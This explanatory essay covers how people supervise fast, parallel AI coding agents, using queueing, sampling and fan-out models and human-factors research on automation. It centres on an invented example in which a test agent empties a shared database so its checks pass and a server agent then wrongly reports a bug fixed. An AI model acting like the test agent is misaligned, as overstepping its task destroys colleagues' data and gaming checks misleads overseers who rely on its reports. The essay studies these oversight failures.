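# Supervising AI systems that act faster than people: keeping track of their state and regaining control

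## Supervising systems that act faster than people

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. It can run commands, edit files, query a database or send messages, and it chooses most of these steps without detailed instructions. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that run at the same time and share work, resources or messages. The supervisor is the person or team responsible for watching such a system and intervening in it. Supervision gets difficult when agents change things faster than the supervisor can read about the changes, a problem software developers now face in their everyday work.

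### A developer with three agents

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in separate terminal windows. One builds a website feature, another fixes a server bug, and the third writes tests. The half-hour of work described below, including the mistake in it, is invented.

At 10:00 the developer hands out the tasks. The website agent starts on a settings page, the server agent has to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and the test agent has to write checks for the payment code. At 10:04 the server agent stops to ask whether the repaired code should refund a double charge automatically or flag it for the accounts team. The developer is reading the website agent's files in another window and misses the question.

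At 10:09 the test agent's checks keep failing on leftover records, so it empties the test database, a copy of customer orders that the whole team uses for testing. It reruns the checks, and they pass. The command takes less than a second, and new output soon pushes it off the screen. At 10:12 the website agent finishes, and the developer looks over the page and asks for a dark theme. The developer doesn't notice until 10:18 that the server window has had no new output for a while, and then answers a question that has been waiting for fourteen minutes. The server agent resumes, searches the emptied test database for double charges, finds none, and at 10:23 reports that the bug no longer occurs. At 10:31 a colleague asks where the test orders have gone.

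The developer now has to work out the system state, which is what every agent is doing, has done, is permitted to do and has in progress. They need to find out which agent emptied the database, whether any agent is still writing to it, and whether the server agent's message is reliable.

Regaining control is a separate problem. Closing the test agent's window stops the agent but doesn't restore the lost orders. The server agent still has a false result and may build on it. The website agent has done nothing wrong, so stopping it would waste good work. The test agent has to be stopped before anyone loads a backup, or it may empty the database again.

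A supervisor needs some grasp of the system's state before intervening. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on supervisory control, describes the operator's main job as estimating that state and then deciding whether the system needs human skill. But knowing the state does not give the supervisor control. Long and colleagues built a dashboard for parallel coding agents and had 16 developers do matched tasks with and without it. With the dashboard and its planning tools, the developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and found it easier to keep track. Their sense of control did not improve significantly, and neither did their own ratings of how well they had redirected the agents. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement, and it measured the feeling of control rather than control itself. Still, the result fits the case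 at 10:31, where even a perfect display would have shown the developer that the database was empty without restoring it.

Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers, eight of whom said they usually ran three sessions at once. All 14 described coordinating and monitoring the sessions as a real burden. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these signals most often. The researchers recruited people inside their own organisation who already ran agents in parallel, so the results are weak evidence about developers in general. If anything, newcomers would probably miss more.

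### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and other human-factors researchers have for decades called the developer's position supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it strictly as an arrangement in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting and sensing again. The researchers took the term from the supervision of staff, in which a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

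Their supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. The developer planned by dividing the work into three, instructed each agent, and monitored by glancing between windows, but started intervening late, at 10:31. Learning might mean giving the next test agent its own database. The steps happen on different timescales, since the supervisor makes small corrections within moments while monitoring, but a lesson reaches the next plan only after a long delay. *Automation*, Sheridan's short later account of the same idea, lists six functions because it separates diagnosing problems from monitoring and intervening. This separation suits the case well, because at 10:23 the developer was monitoring but diagnosed nothing.

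Sheridan and Hennessy also accept that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, partly automated system. They therefore ask for a design that gives the person only the information a decision needs, in the form that is easiest to understand, with alerts for conditions that may need attention and some help in comparing the options. Three scrolling terminal windows do nearly the opposite. They print everything and display a deleted database no more prominently than a renamed file, so the developer has to find the difference. On this view, the developer missed the command at 10:09 mainly because of the setup, and telling them to pay closer attention would not help much.

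### Three levels of situation awareness

Losing track of a system can be described more exactly as losing situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, quotes the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of the term, which has three levels. A person perceives the relevant elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean, and projects what will happen to them in the near future.

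The levels can fail separately. At 10:04 perception failed because the question was on one screen and the developer was looking at another. At 10:23 perception worked but comprehension failed. The developer read the message that the bug no longer occurred, but did not realize that the double charges had vanished along with all the other orders. As a result, projection also failed. The developer expected the ticket to be closed, but the shop was likely to go on charging people twice.

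A flashing alert would have fixed the failure at 10:04 but would not have helped at 10:23, because the message would have appeared as a finished task. To question it, the developer needed to connect it with a command in a different window fourteen minutes earlier.

The National Academies cite an analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the count doesn't show how many other studies looked for this link and didn't find it. The three levels of situation awareness are still useful for describing what a supervisor failed to know. Experiments on how automation reduces situation awareness provide separate, stronger evidence.

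### In, on and out of the loop

How much the developer can do about an agent depends on the level of control, meaning how people and the system divide decisions and actions at a given time. Researchers have drawn up detailed scales for this, but the common shorthand is whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the best-known definitions, which apply to robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction.

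The developer was in the loop for the server agent's question, since that agent waited for an answer. For the test agent, the developer was on the loop, free to stop it at any time but with no practical chance to do so before the database was empty. Human Rights Watch describes a similar case for weapons, and counts a weapon with a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited. The National Academies likewise do not expect a person on the loop to step in before an error when operations run too fast or carry too much data for people to manage. The person can still switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

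Writers on AI agents use "in the loop" far more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses can serve as training data. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) applies the phrase to anyone who can review and steer an agent's actions throughout its work, which seems closer to "on the loop" in the weapons vocabulary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several roles the phrase can cover, from setting a goal to investigating an incident. It adds that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the person has been notified of that action but has no control over it.

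In human-factors research, "out of the loop" also describes a supervisor who no longer knows enough about automated work to take it over. At 10:31 the developer still has every permission needed to redirect the server agent but is out of the loop in this sense, because any new instruction would be based on a wrong picture of the database. This second meaning is more useful for AI agents, because a supervisor can keep the formal right to intervene long after losing the knowledge needed to take over.

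*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that both the "in" and the "on" models assume identifiable points where a person can intervene, and that this way of working reaches structural limits with AI agents. The test agent's command partly supports this, because there was no usable moment to intervene between its start and its end. But the server agent did stop and wait because it had a question, and a developer could have made the test agent wait before deleting shared data, or refused it permission to delete. Points of intervention are therefore partly a design choice, though it is hard to know in advance where they belong.

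### Why several agents are harder than one fast machine

A single fast machine produces one sequence of events. They may happen too quickly to follow live, but a person can read the whole record afterwards, and switching the machine off ends the activity.

The developer has three sequences running concurrently, and each looks fine alone. The test agent cleared old records and its checks passed. The server agent searched for a fault and found none. The error appears only when someone compares the two logs and sees that the deletion came before the search. Sheridan and Hennessy expected something like this. They describe complexity as growing with the number of subsystems, the time information takes to travel, and coupling, the degree to which one part affects another. They add that separating the parts can be efficient in normal operation but can make the system's state very hard to assess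 when something goes wrong.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly as agents are added. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three agents make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Most pairs may never interact, but a supervisor who doesn't know which ones do has to consider them all. This is presumably why 11 of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided the code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's outputs. One of the 14 could hand work to 20 cloud sessions and used them for small, isolated issues. The developer in the example had separated the code but forgotten to separate the database.

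Errors spread through these connections and change form as they go. A deletion produced an empty search result, which led to a report that the bug had gone. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the consequences of an agent's false or garbled use of a tool cascade through a plan with many steps. They also point to failures in systems managed by an orchestrator, a program that hands out tasks to other agents, when one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or the other does not ask for it. This can happen without any malfunction. The test agent never posted a notice about the database, and the server agent never checked whether the database held any orders.

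Agents may also start other agents. A server agent might launch one helper to search the payment records and another to draft the repair, and the developer who opened three sessions would then be responsible for five agents, two of them without a window. Closing the parent's window may not stop the helpers, depending on how the software launched them. Sheridan and Hennessy already allowed for computers that supervise other computers through several levels, but the number of levels can now change while the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

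In 2022 the National Academies listed managing several AI systems, each with a different amount of authority, as a gap in research. They asked for studies of how such systems depend on one another, what behaviour emerges from that dependence, and how much mental effort a person spends just keeping track of them.

### Three kinds of speed

"Faster than people" covers three different conditions, and a measure that helps with one may be useless against another.

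The most obvious case is the speed of a single action. Emptying the database took less than a second, which is too fast for any supervisor to read and react, however closely they watch. The data has to be protected beforehand by a permission or a required approval, or recovered afterwards from a backup.

Three agents working in parallel may produce more than one attentive reader can take in, even if each is slow enough to follow on its own. Mitchell and colleagues note that even one agent can generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and every added agent divides the user's attention further. Using fewer agents or better summaries would help, but a half-second delay before each command would make little difference.

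Supervisors can also fall behind because agents run unattended for long periods. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that agents can work on a problem "for hours, days". Even a single agent working at a pace anyone could follow will be far ahead of a supervisor who comes back the next morning. The supervisor will have forgotten some of the instructions, and later steps will rest on early mistakes. In the example, an error stood for 22 minutes and misled one other agent. If the developer had left for the weekend at 10:10, the server agent would still have been waiting for its answer, but the test agent could have built two days of work on an empty database.

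Other fields faced these conditions before AI agents existed. Electronic trading is the clearest case of single actions too fast for a person. In process plants such as refineries and power stations, a few operators may have to follow many changing readings at once, and in aircraft, pilots may suddenly be needed after long stretches of automatic flight. Engineers in those fields could often decide in advance which dangers needed an automatic response. In nuclear power plants, as Sheridan and Hennessy describe them, electronic systems triggered the main safeguards against extreme faults, and people took the follow-up actions and managed the milder failures. AI agents can combine all three kinds of speed, and they make that advance planning harder. Developers build them to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures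 beforehand, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

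## How much time a supervisor has, and how much is needed

An intervention helps only if it takes effect before the harm becomes permanent. The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and harm that nobody can reverse, and the supervisor has to fit four things into it:

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time for the intervention to take effect < time budget*

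In the example of the developer with three agents, the test agent emptied the team's shared database at 10:09. Suppose a scheduled job will overwrite the team's only backup with the empty database at 10:40. The developer then has 31 minutes to save the orders. Detection takes 22 of them, because nobody notices anything until a colleague asks at 10:31. If the developer needs five minutes to compare the logs, one to decide and one to cancel the backup job, the job is cancelled at 10:38 and the orders are safe. If the colleague had asked at 10:34, the same response would have come a minute too late.

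Most of the delay comes before the developer knows anything is wrong. A faster way to cancel the job would have saved a minute at most, whereas an alert at 10:10 would have saved 21 minutes. The time available also depends on the setup. The developer would have had less than a second with no backup, and days with a week of daily backups.

Supervisors can't make up for a lack of time simply by rushing. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on time pressure and reports that rushed people attend to fewer cues and may settle for less evidence, which makes their decisions faster but potentially less accurate. A rushed developer might load the backup before stopping the test agent. Neerincx and colleagues conclude that meaningful human control depends on how much time people have for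 informed judgment as well as on who makes the decision.

### What the agents do in the meantime

Agents carry on working while the supervisor catches up. The number of actions they take before the supervisor regains control is:

*number of agents × actions per agent per minute × total delay in minutes*

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast coding agents act in everyday work. Its logs come from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. They cover about 4,300 sessions and 430,000 tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or editing a file. An average request led to 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, or about 2.5 calls a minute.

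At that rate, three agents working through the whole 29-minute delay would make about 220 tool calls. The total in the developer example would be lower, because the server agent spent nine minutes waiting for an answer and the website agent was idle for part of the time. But if the agents had started two helpers without the developer noticing, the total could have reached about 360. Halving the delay reduces the number of actions as much as halving the number of agents, with less loss of useful work.

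The formula measures how much a supervisor will have to check, not how much damage the agents do, so it counts reading a file and deleting a database as one action each. If one call in fifty changed something outside the agent's own files, the developer would have about four such changes to find among the 220 calls. The average rate also doesn't show how much requests vary. Half of those in the logs needed at most two tool calls, while one in ten needed 30 or more. 70% of Claude Code's calls finished in under a second, so a person watching live would usually see an action only after it was over.

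### Writing speed and reading speed

In a comparison by Long and colleagues, coding agents generate 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. Both figures come from other research, and the comparison is less precise than it looks.

Zhu and colleagues report the agents' median speeds as 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. For each step, they divided the number of tokens the model produced by the time between its latest input and its last piece of output, which includes the pause before the model starts writing. Without that pause, they estimate a median of 61.3 tokens a second for Codex. The logs end in June 2026, so the figures don't cover models released since then.

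Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At three-quarters of a word per token, the average is 5.3 tokens a second, and the usual range is about 3.9 to 6.7.

Three agents that each write 40 tokens a second produce 72,000 tokens in ten minutes. That is about 54,000 words, or nearly four hours of reading.

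In practice agents spend more than half of their time waiting for tools to finish, so they don't write continuously. Zhu and colleagues recorded 186.9 million output tokens over 2,783 hours of response time, or about 19 tokens a second. At that rate the three agents would produce a little under two hours of reading in ten minutes. Some of it would be unreadable, because both products encrypt the model's reasoning in their logs. Reasoning made up about 41% of Codex's output. If the share were the same for all three agents, the developer would still have about an hour of reading for every ten minutes of work.

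Other corrections increase the time a supervisor needs. Brysbaert's figure is for prose, and code generally takes longer to read. Long and colleagues cite a blogger's estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute while an agent writes 140 to 200, though a blog post is weak evidence. The output count also leaves out what tools return, such as error messages and file contents, some of which a supervisor must read to judge whether the agent is right.

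Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure of about 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task. Reading 3,200 words takes about 13 minutes, roughly three times as long as the average request took in Zhu and colleagues' logs. The ratio is only approximate because the two figures come from different sets of users, but it suggests that a person couldn't read all the output of even one busy agent.

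### How often to look

A supervisor who can't read everything has to look from time to time, and research on how often to look began long before there were AI agents. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders applied the sampling theorem from communications engineering to people watching dials. The theorem requires at least two samples for every cycle of a changing signal's fastest component in order to reconstruct the signal. If a dial's fastest cycle takes ten minutes, a supervisor has to look at it about every five minutes to follow it. Senders found that people looked more often at dials that moved faster, but they tended to check the slow ones too often and the fast ones not often enough.

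Thomas Sheridan's *On how often the supervisor should sample* (1970) extended the problem to include the time and effort each look takes and the harm from acting on old information. What the supervisor learned from a look becomes less useful as the system changes, so the best interval balances that harm against the time and effort of looking again.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a look takes *c* minutes, an agent goes wrong *r* times a minute on average, and every minute before the supervisor notices adds *h* minutes of repair work. With a look every *T* minutes, trouble goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. Looking and repairing together then cost *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2 minutes of work per minute, and this is lowest when:

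*T* = √(2*c* / *rh*)

If checking an agent takes half a minute, each agent goes wrong once an hour, and each minute of delay adds a minute of repairs, the supervisor should check each agent about every 7.7 minutes. If each minute of delay instead adds four minutes of repairs, the interval only halves, to 3.9 minutes.

This calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. When harm becomes irreversible at a particular moment, the time budget sets a stricter limit on the time between checks. The developer needed seven minutes to understand the deletion, decide and act, so with a budget of 31 minutes they had to check at least once every 24 minutes.

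Senders' dials moved continuously, so one reading gave some idea of the next. A database can go from thousands of orders to none in a second, without any such warning. The developer could still have discovered the loss at any time after 10:09 by checking the number of orders, which stayed at zero, whereas the deletion command soon scrolled out of view. Occasional checks therefore work much better on the current state of the things agents can change than on the running text of their actions.

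### How many agents one person can serve

In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Dan Olsen and his colleagues worked on a similar problem with robots. They wanted to know how many robots one operator could handle, a number they named fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again:

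*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time*

If an AI agent works for 90 seconds and then needs an answer that takes the supervisor 30 seconds, its fan-out is 120/30, or 4. The supervisor answers one agent while the other three work, and reaches each of them just as it stops. If the agent could work alone for nine and a half minutes, fan-out would rise to 20. This is why small, isolated tasks suit large numbers of agents. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues could hand such tasks to 20 sessions.

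The formula requires perfect timing. In practice two agents may need help at once, or the supervisor may not notice that one has stopped. Jacob Crandall, Mary Cummings and their colleagues, who studied people supervising several unmanned vehicles, corrected for this by adding waiting time:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each agent waits 30 seconds on average before the supervisor gets to it, fan-out falls from 4 to 2.5, so in practice the supervisor can handle two agents. In the example, the server agent's question waited 14 minutes. If every question waited that long, fan-out would be 1.1, and the developer would gain almost nothing from a second agent.

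Measured response times range from seconds to tens of minutes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives 23.9 and 13.8 seconds for people's interventions in the work of agents that use websites, but people in such a study are already watching the agent. In the everyday logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median wait for a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. Many of those developers had presumably gone to a meeting or home for the night, and often the agent had finished and no longer needed an answer. A 30-second answer is therefore realistic for a simple question to someone who is paying attention, but someone who first has to remember what the agent was doing needs longer. Experiments on takeover, in which a person resumes a task from an automated system, have measured that extra time directly.

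### When questions queue up

*Queue & AI* (2026) treats an organisation as a single queue in which tasks compete for human attention. Utilisation, the share of time that people are busy, is the rate at which tasks arrive multiplied by the average human time each one takes, divided by the human time available. The same calculation works for one supervisor. Three agents that each ask a question every two minutes produce 1.5 questions a minute. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the supervisor is busy for 45 seconds of every minute, or 75% of the time. A fourth agent brings this to 100%.

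A supervisor who is busy 75% of the time may seem to have plenty of slack. But questions arrive at irregular times, and some take longer to answer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, both the gaps between questions and the answer times vary at random around their averages. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a question is then:

*utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × average answer time*

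With three agents this is 0.75/0.25 × 30 seconds, or a minute and a half. With four agents the denominator is zero and the queue grows without limit. The supervisor could keep up only if each question arrived exactly as the last answer ended. When questions arrive unevenly, the supervisor is sometimes idle and cannot make up that time later to clear the backlog left by bursts of questions.

Some questions also wait much longer than the average. In the three-agent queue, about 6% wait more than five minutes before the supervisor starts on them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, requires developers to state a reversibility window for each kind of decision that an agent must pass to a person. If the wait exceeds a limit tied to that window, the system refuses the action by default. With a five-minute limit, the system would refuse roughly one in sixteen actions in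 the three-agent queue because the supervisor was too busy to consider them in time. This is safer than letting the actions through, as long as refusing them does no harm.

Irregular answer times can make the average wait much longer even when the supervisor is no busier overall. Suppose 19 questions in 20 take 15 seconds to answer and the twentieth needs an investigation of five and a quarter minutes. The average answer time is still 30 seconds and utilisation is still 75%, but the average wait rises from 1.5 minutes to 4.3. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait would be 45 seconds. *Queue & AI* makes the related point that when organisations give more tasks to AI, waiting times change partly because the variability of human time per task changes. A supervisor of agents probably has an uneven workload, with many quick approvals and an occasional serious problem.

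The simple queue overestimates the backlog when agents pause for an answer. A paused agent can't ask another question, so four agents can never have more than four questions waiting. The table compares the two cases. It assumes that an agent works for an average of 90 seconds after each answer before asking its next question, and that the supervisor takes an average of 30 seconds to answer. Both times vary at random.

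| Agents | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait if agents pause | Supervisor busy if agents pause | Agents working at any moment if agents pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 8 seconds | 47% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 90 seconds | 18 seconds | 65% | 2.0 |
| 4 | grows without limit | 31 seconds | 79% | 2.4 |
| 6 | grows without limit | 70 seconds | 95% | 2.8 |
| 8 | grows without limit | 122 seconds | 99% | 3.0 |

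The queue stays finite only because agents stop working while they wait for answers. With eight agents instead of four, the average number working rises from 2.4 to 3.0, and the supervisor spends nearly every minute answering questions.

That leaves almost no time for checking agents that haven't asked anything. With half-minute checks every 7.7 minutes, as in the earlier calculation, three agents need another 19% of the supervisor's time, which is just about manageable on top of the 65% spent on answers. Four agents need 26% for checks and 79% for answers, a total of 105%. The supervisor will probably skip checks to answer questions, because an agent with an open question has visibly stopped, while an agent that needs checking appears to be working normally. Skipping checks could mean missing a case like the test agent that emptied the database, which never asked a question.

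Some agents don't pause while a question is open. They may move on to another part of the task and collect more questions as they go. If they keep asking at the same rate, the simple queue is the better model and the backlog can grow without limit. They may also assume an answer after a time limit and continue, which keeps the queue short because the supervisor is no longer making some of the decisions.

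### Where the models break down

All of these calculations assume that a supervisor can tell when an agent needs attention, which is often not the case. Fan-out depends on neglect time, the time an agent can work acceptably without attention, and a supervisor may not notice when that time has run out. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* describes the inability to ask for help as a key limitation of current agents, which keep going at a constant pace unless someone interrupts them. If capacity is measured by the number of questions agents ask, an agent that never asks appears to have endless neglect time and unlimited fan-out, so the most overconfident agents look the easiest to supervise.

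The models also treat every answer as equally good. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval gates, points at which an agent must wait for a person's permission, with reviewers who tire as requests mount up. After hundreds of harmless requests, the reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous one too, so a system that asks about everything can end up less safe than one that asks selectively. The paper applies a model of fatigue to scored agent actions and doesn't test human reviewers, so its results can't be used to determine how many requests are too many. But fatigue can make queues a misleading measure of oversight. If a reviewer stops reading and answers in two seconds instead of 30, the queue vanishes and every measure in the table improves, even though the supervision has become worse.

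Interaction between agents causes more fundamental problems, starting with longer answer times. When agents work separately, the supervisor can answer an agent's question by looking only at that agent's window. When they share a database, the supervisor may first have to check what the other agents have done to it. If this adds 15 seconds to a 30-second answer, the original fan-out of 4 falls to 3. Each extra agent also adds work to check once it starts, which reduces the capacity that seemed to justify adding it.

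Shared resources also make questions arrive together. The queueing formulas assume that agents' questions arrive independently, but an emptied database could stop every agent that uses it within the same minute. If three questions arrive at once, the last waits a full minute even if the supervisor was idle beforehand. Restoring the database may be the right answer to all three, but a supervisor who takes them one at a time could give two agents bad instructions before discovering this.

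A pause can also spread from one agent to another. If the website agent needs code from the server agent, and the server agent is waiting for the developer to answer a question, both stop. The table counts only one of them as waiting, so it overestimates how much work gets done.

Agents can overload each other even without a supervisor. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) ran simulations in which AI models had to exchange information to complete tasks, then increased the number of agents from 10 to 20. Most models completed more tasks in total, but efficiency fell for nearly all of them. It dropped from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, apparently because the agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work in time. Newer models may coordinate better, but the result suggests that neglect time measured with one agent may not apply to 20.

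Finally, interaction between agents can shorten the time budget. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate work to one another, activity speeds up and failures have consequences sooner. They add that delegation also increases the supervisor's workload, and that outputs which are valid separately may conflict when combined. Their paper reviews testing practices and doesn't measure these effects, but the server agent example shows how they could arise. That agent went from an empty database to reporting that the bug was gone in five minutes. If the developer had let another agent close tickets and release code based on such reports, a customer could have been charged twice before anyone asked about the missing orders. The developer then couldn't have relied on having the full 31 minutes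 before the backup job to intervene.

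## How people lose track of automated work and take it over again

In the example of the developer with three agents, the deadline for saving the team's orders was 10:40, and the calculation allowed five minutes for comparing the logs. Whether five minutes is realistic depends on how much the developer still knows about the work when the problem is discovered. People who hand a task to a machine but stay responsible for it tend to lose that knowledge. Human-factors researchers worked out most of the reasons by studying process plants and cockpits, decades before anyone supervised an AI agent.

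*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, considers plants in which a computer handles normal operation and a human operator has to step in when something goes wrong. Designers may automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out, and then gets less practice at them.

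### From doing to watching

Someone who controls a process by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it. Bainbridge describes this picture as consisting of the operator's predictions and decisions, including what they intend to do next, rather than the raw readings. It takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

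An operator who only watches sees the readings but hasn't made the decisions behind them. If the developer had written the payment tests by hand, they would have had to think about the leftover records, and they might well have remembered who else used the database before clearing it. Because the agent did that work, the developer never considered the other users.

Attention also declines. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that automatic alarms have to watch for unlikely faults, but this leaves open who will notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour figure may not apply to coding agents, which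 produce a lot of text. But the events that matter are still rare, and the supervisor has to find them among hundreds of harmless ones.

People monitor automation even less after a long run of good results. Bainbridge expects operators to stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long period. The National Academies add that people often automate a task in order to do something else, so automation both allows and encourages them to turn their attention elsewhere. The developer opened three sessions, for example, to avoid having to watch one.

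People are poor judges of how much awareness they have lost. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly with objective measures. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both answers could be right if, as Endsley suggests, awareness becomes more variable with an autopilot because drivers may look around more at some moments and drift off at others. Drivers who don't notice that their attention has drifted have no reason to look harder.

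Skills fade more slowly, over months or years. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people rarely use it. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they would for normal work.

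Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned from manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. The same may be true of software development. Many of today's supervisors learned to write and debug code before agents could do it, so studies of them could make supervision look easier than it will be for people who start their careers with agents.

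Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it can't correct any further, so the operator sees no trend before then. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Agents often hide failures instead, because they look for a way around whatever blocks them. The test agent removed the records that made its checks fail, so the developer saw only passing checks.

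Bainbridge argues that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear what the person should judge by. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The task is more feasible when there is a simple independent check on the result, such as the number of orders in the database.

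### Measuring the loss

Bainbridge argued mostly from observation and earlier studies. As evidence of the loss of awareness, the National Academies cite experiments, including one from 1995 in which Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. There were five conditions, from least to most automated: participants decided without help, the system advised them, it acted once they agreed, it acted unless they vetoed it, or it decided and acted alone. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide for themselves.

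Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Awareness fell with more automation, but intermediate levels preserved more of it than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. The experiment supports this explanation, because skills fading over months can't explain a loss that appeared during the experiment. But it measured a short delay in a simple task, and a supervisor of AI agents may have much more to catch up on.

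Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation in a 2014 meta-analysis. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A value of 1 means that results always improved with more automation, and −1 means that they always got worse. The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after people had to return to manual work, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The harm seemed most likely once automation began to help people select actions as well as interpret information. The National Academies call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

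The result for recovery is less well supported than the one for routine work. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery. It got worse as automation increased in five of them, and the other four showed no relation or a weak one in the opposite direction. The method also uses ranks, so it can't show whether people took two seconds longer to recover or two minutes longer.

Many researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would avoid the out-of-the-loop problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the assumption that these levels keep people sufficiently involved while still making their work easier, and calls the evidence for it mixed. The National Academies accept that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but judge the improvement generally too small to overcome the problem.

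### Does more automation always mean less control?

In 2017, Endsley turned these findings into a general rule, the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over manual control. Automation can increase by covering more functions, running for longer, operating at a higher level, or handling longer sequences of tasks. AI agents can increase all of these at once. For example, an agent that spends six hours designing, coding and testing a software feature may not ask its overseer any questions.

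Some designs don't follow this rule, and which parts of a task designers automate can matter as much as how much they automate. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber varied which parts of a control task the computer performed. Having the computer carry out decisions improved performance in normal operation but made recovery worse after a failure. When the computer selected among the options, people had higher situation awareness and a lower workload, perhaps because they could give the situation the attention that choosing had taken up.

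Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and those four show little of the expected trade-off. Air traffic controllers, for instance, performed about equally well at every level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The operators' situation awareness rose as the computer took over more of the operating procedures, and the effect was large.

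This seriously challenges the use of student experiments as a guide to professional work. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because only the study of air traffic controllers tested a return to manual work. In their comparison, Jamieson and Skraaning report no such result for the nuclear experiment, which was still unpublished at the time. That experiment shows that well-trained people can stay aware of what highly automated procedures are doing, which contradicts one half of the conundrum, but it doesn't show how well they would cope if the automation failed.

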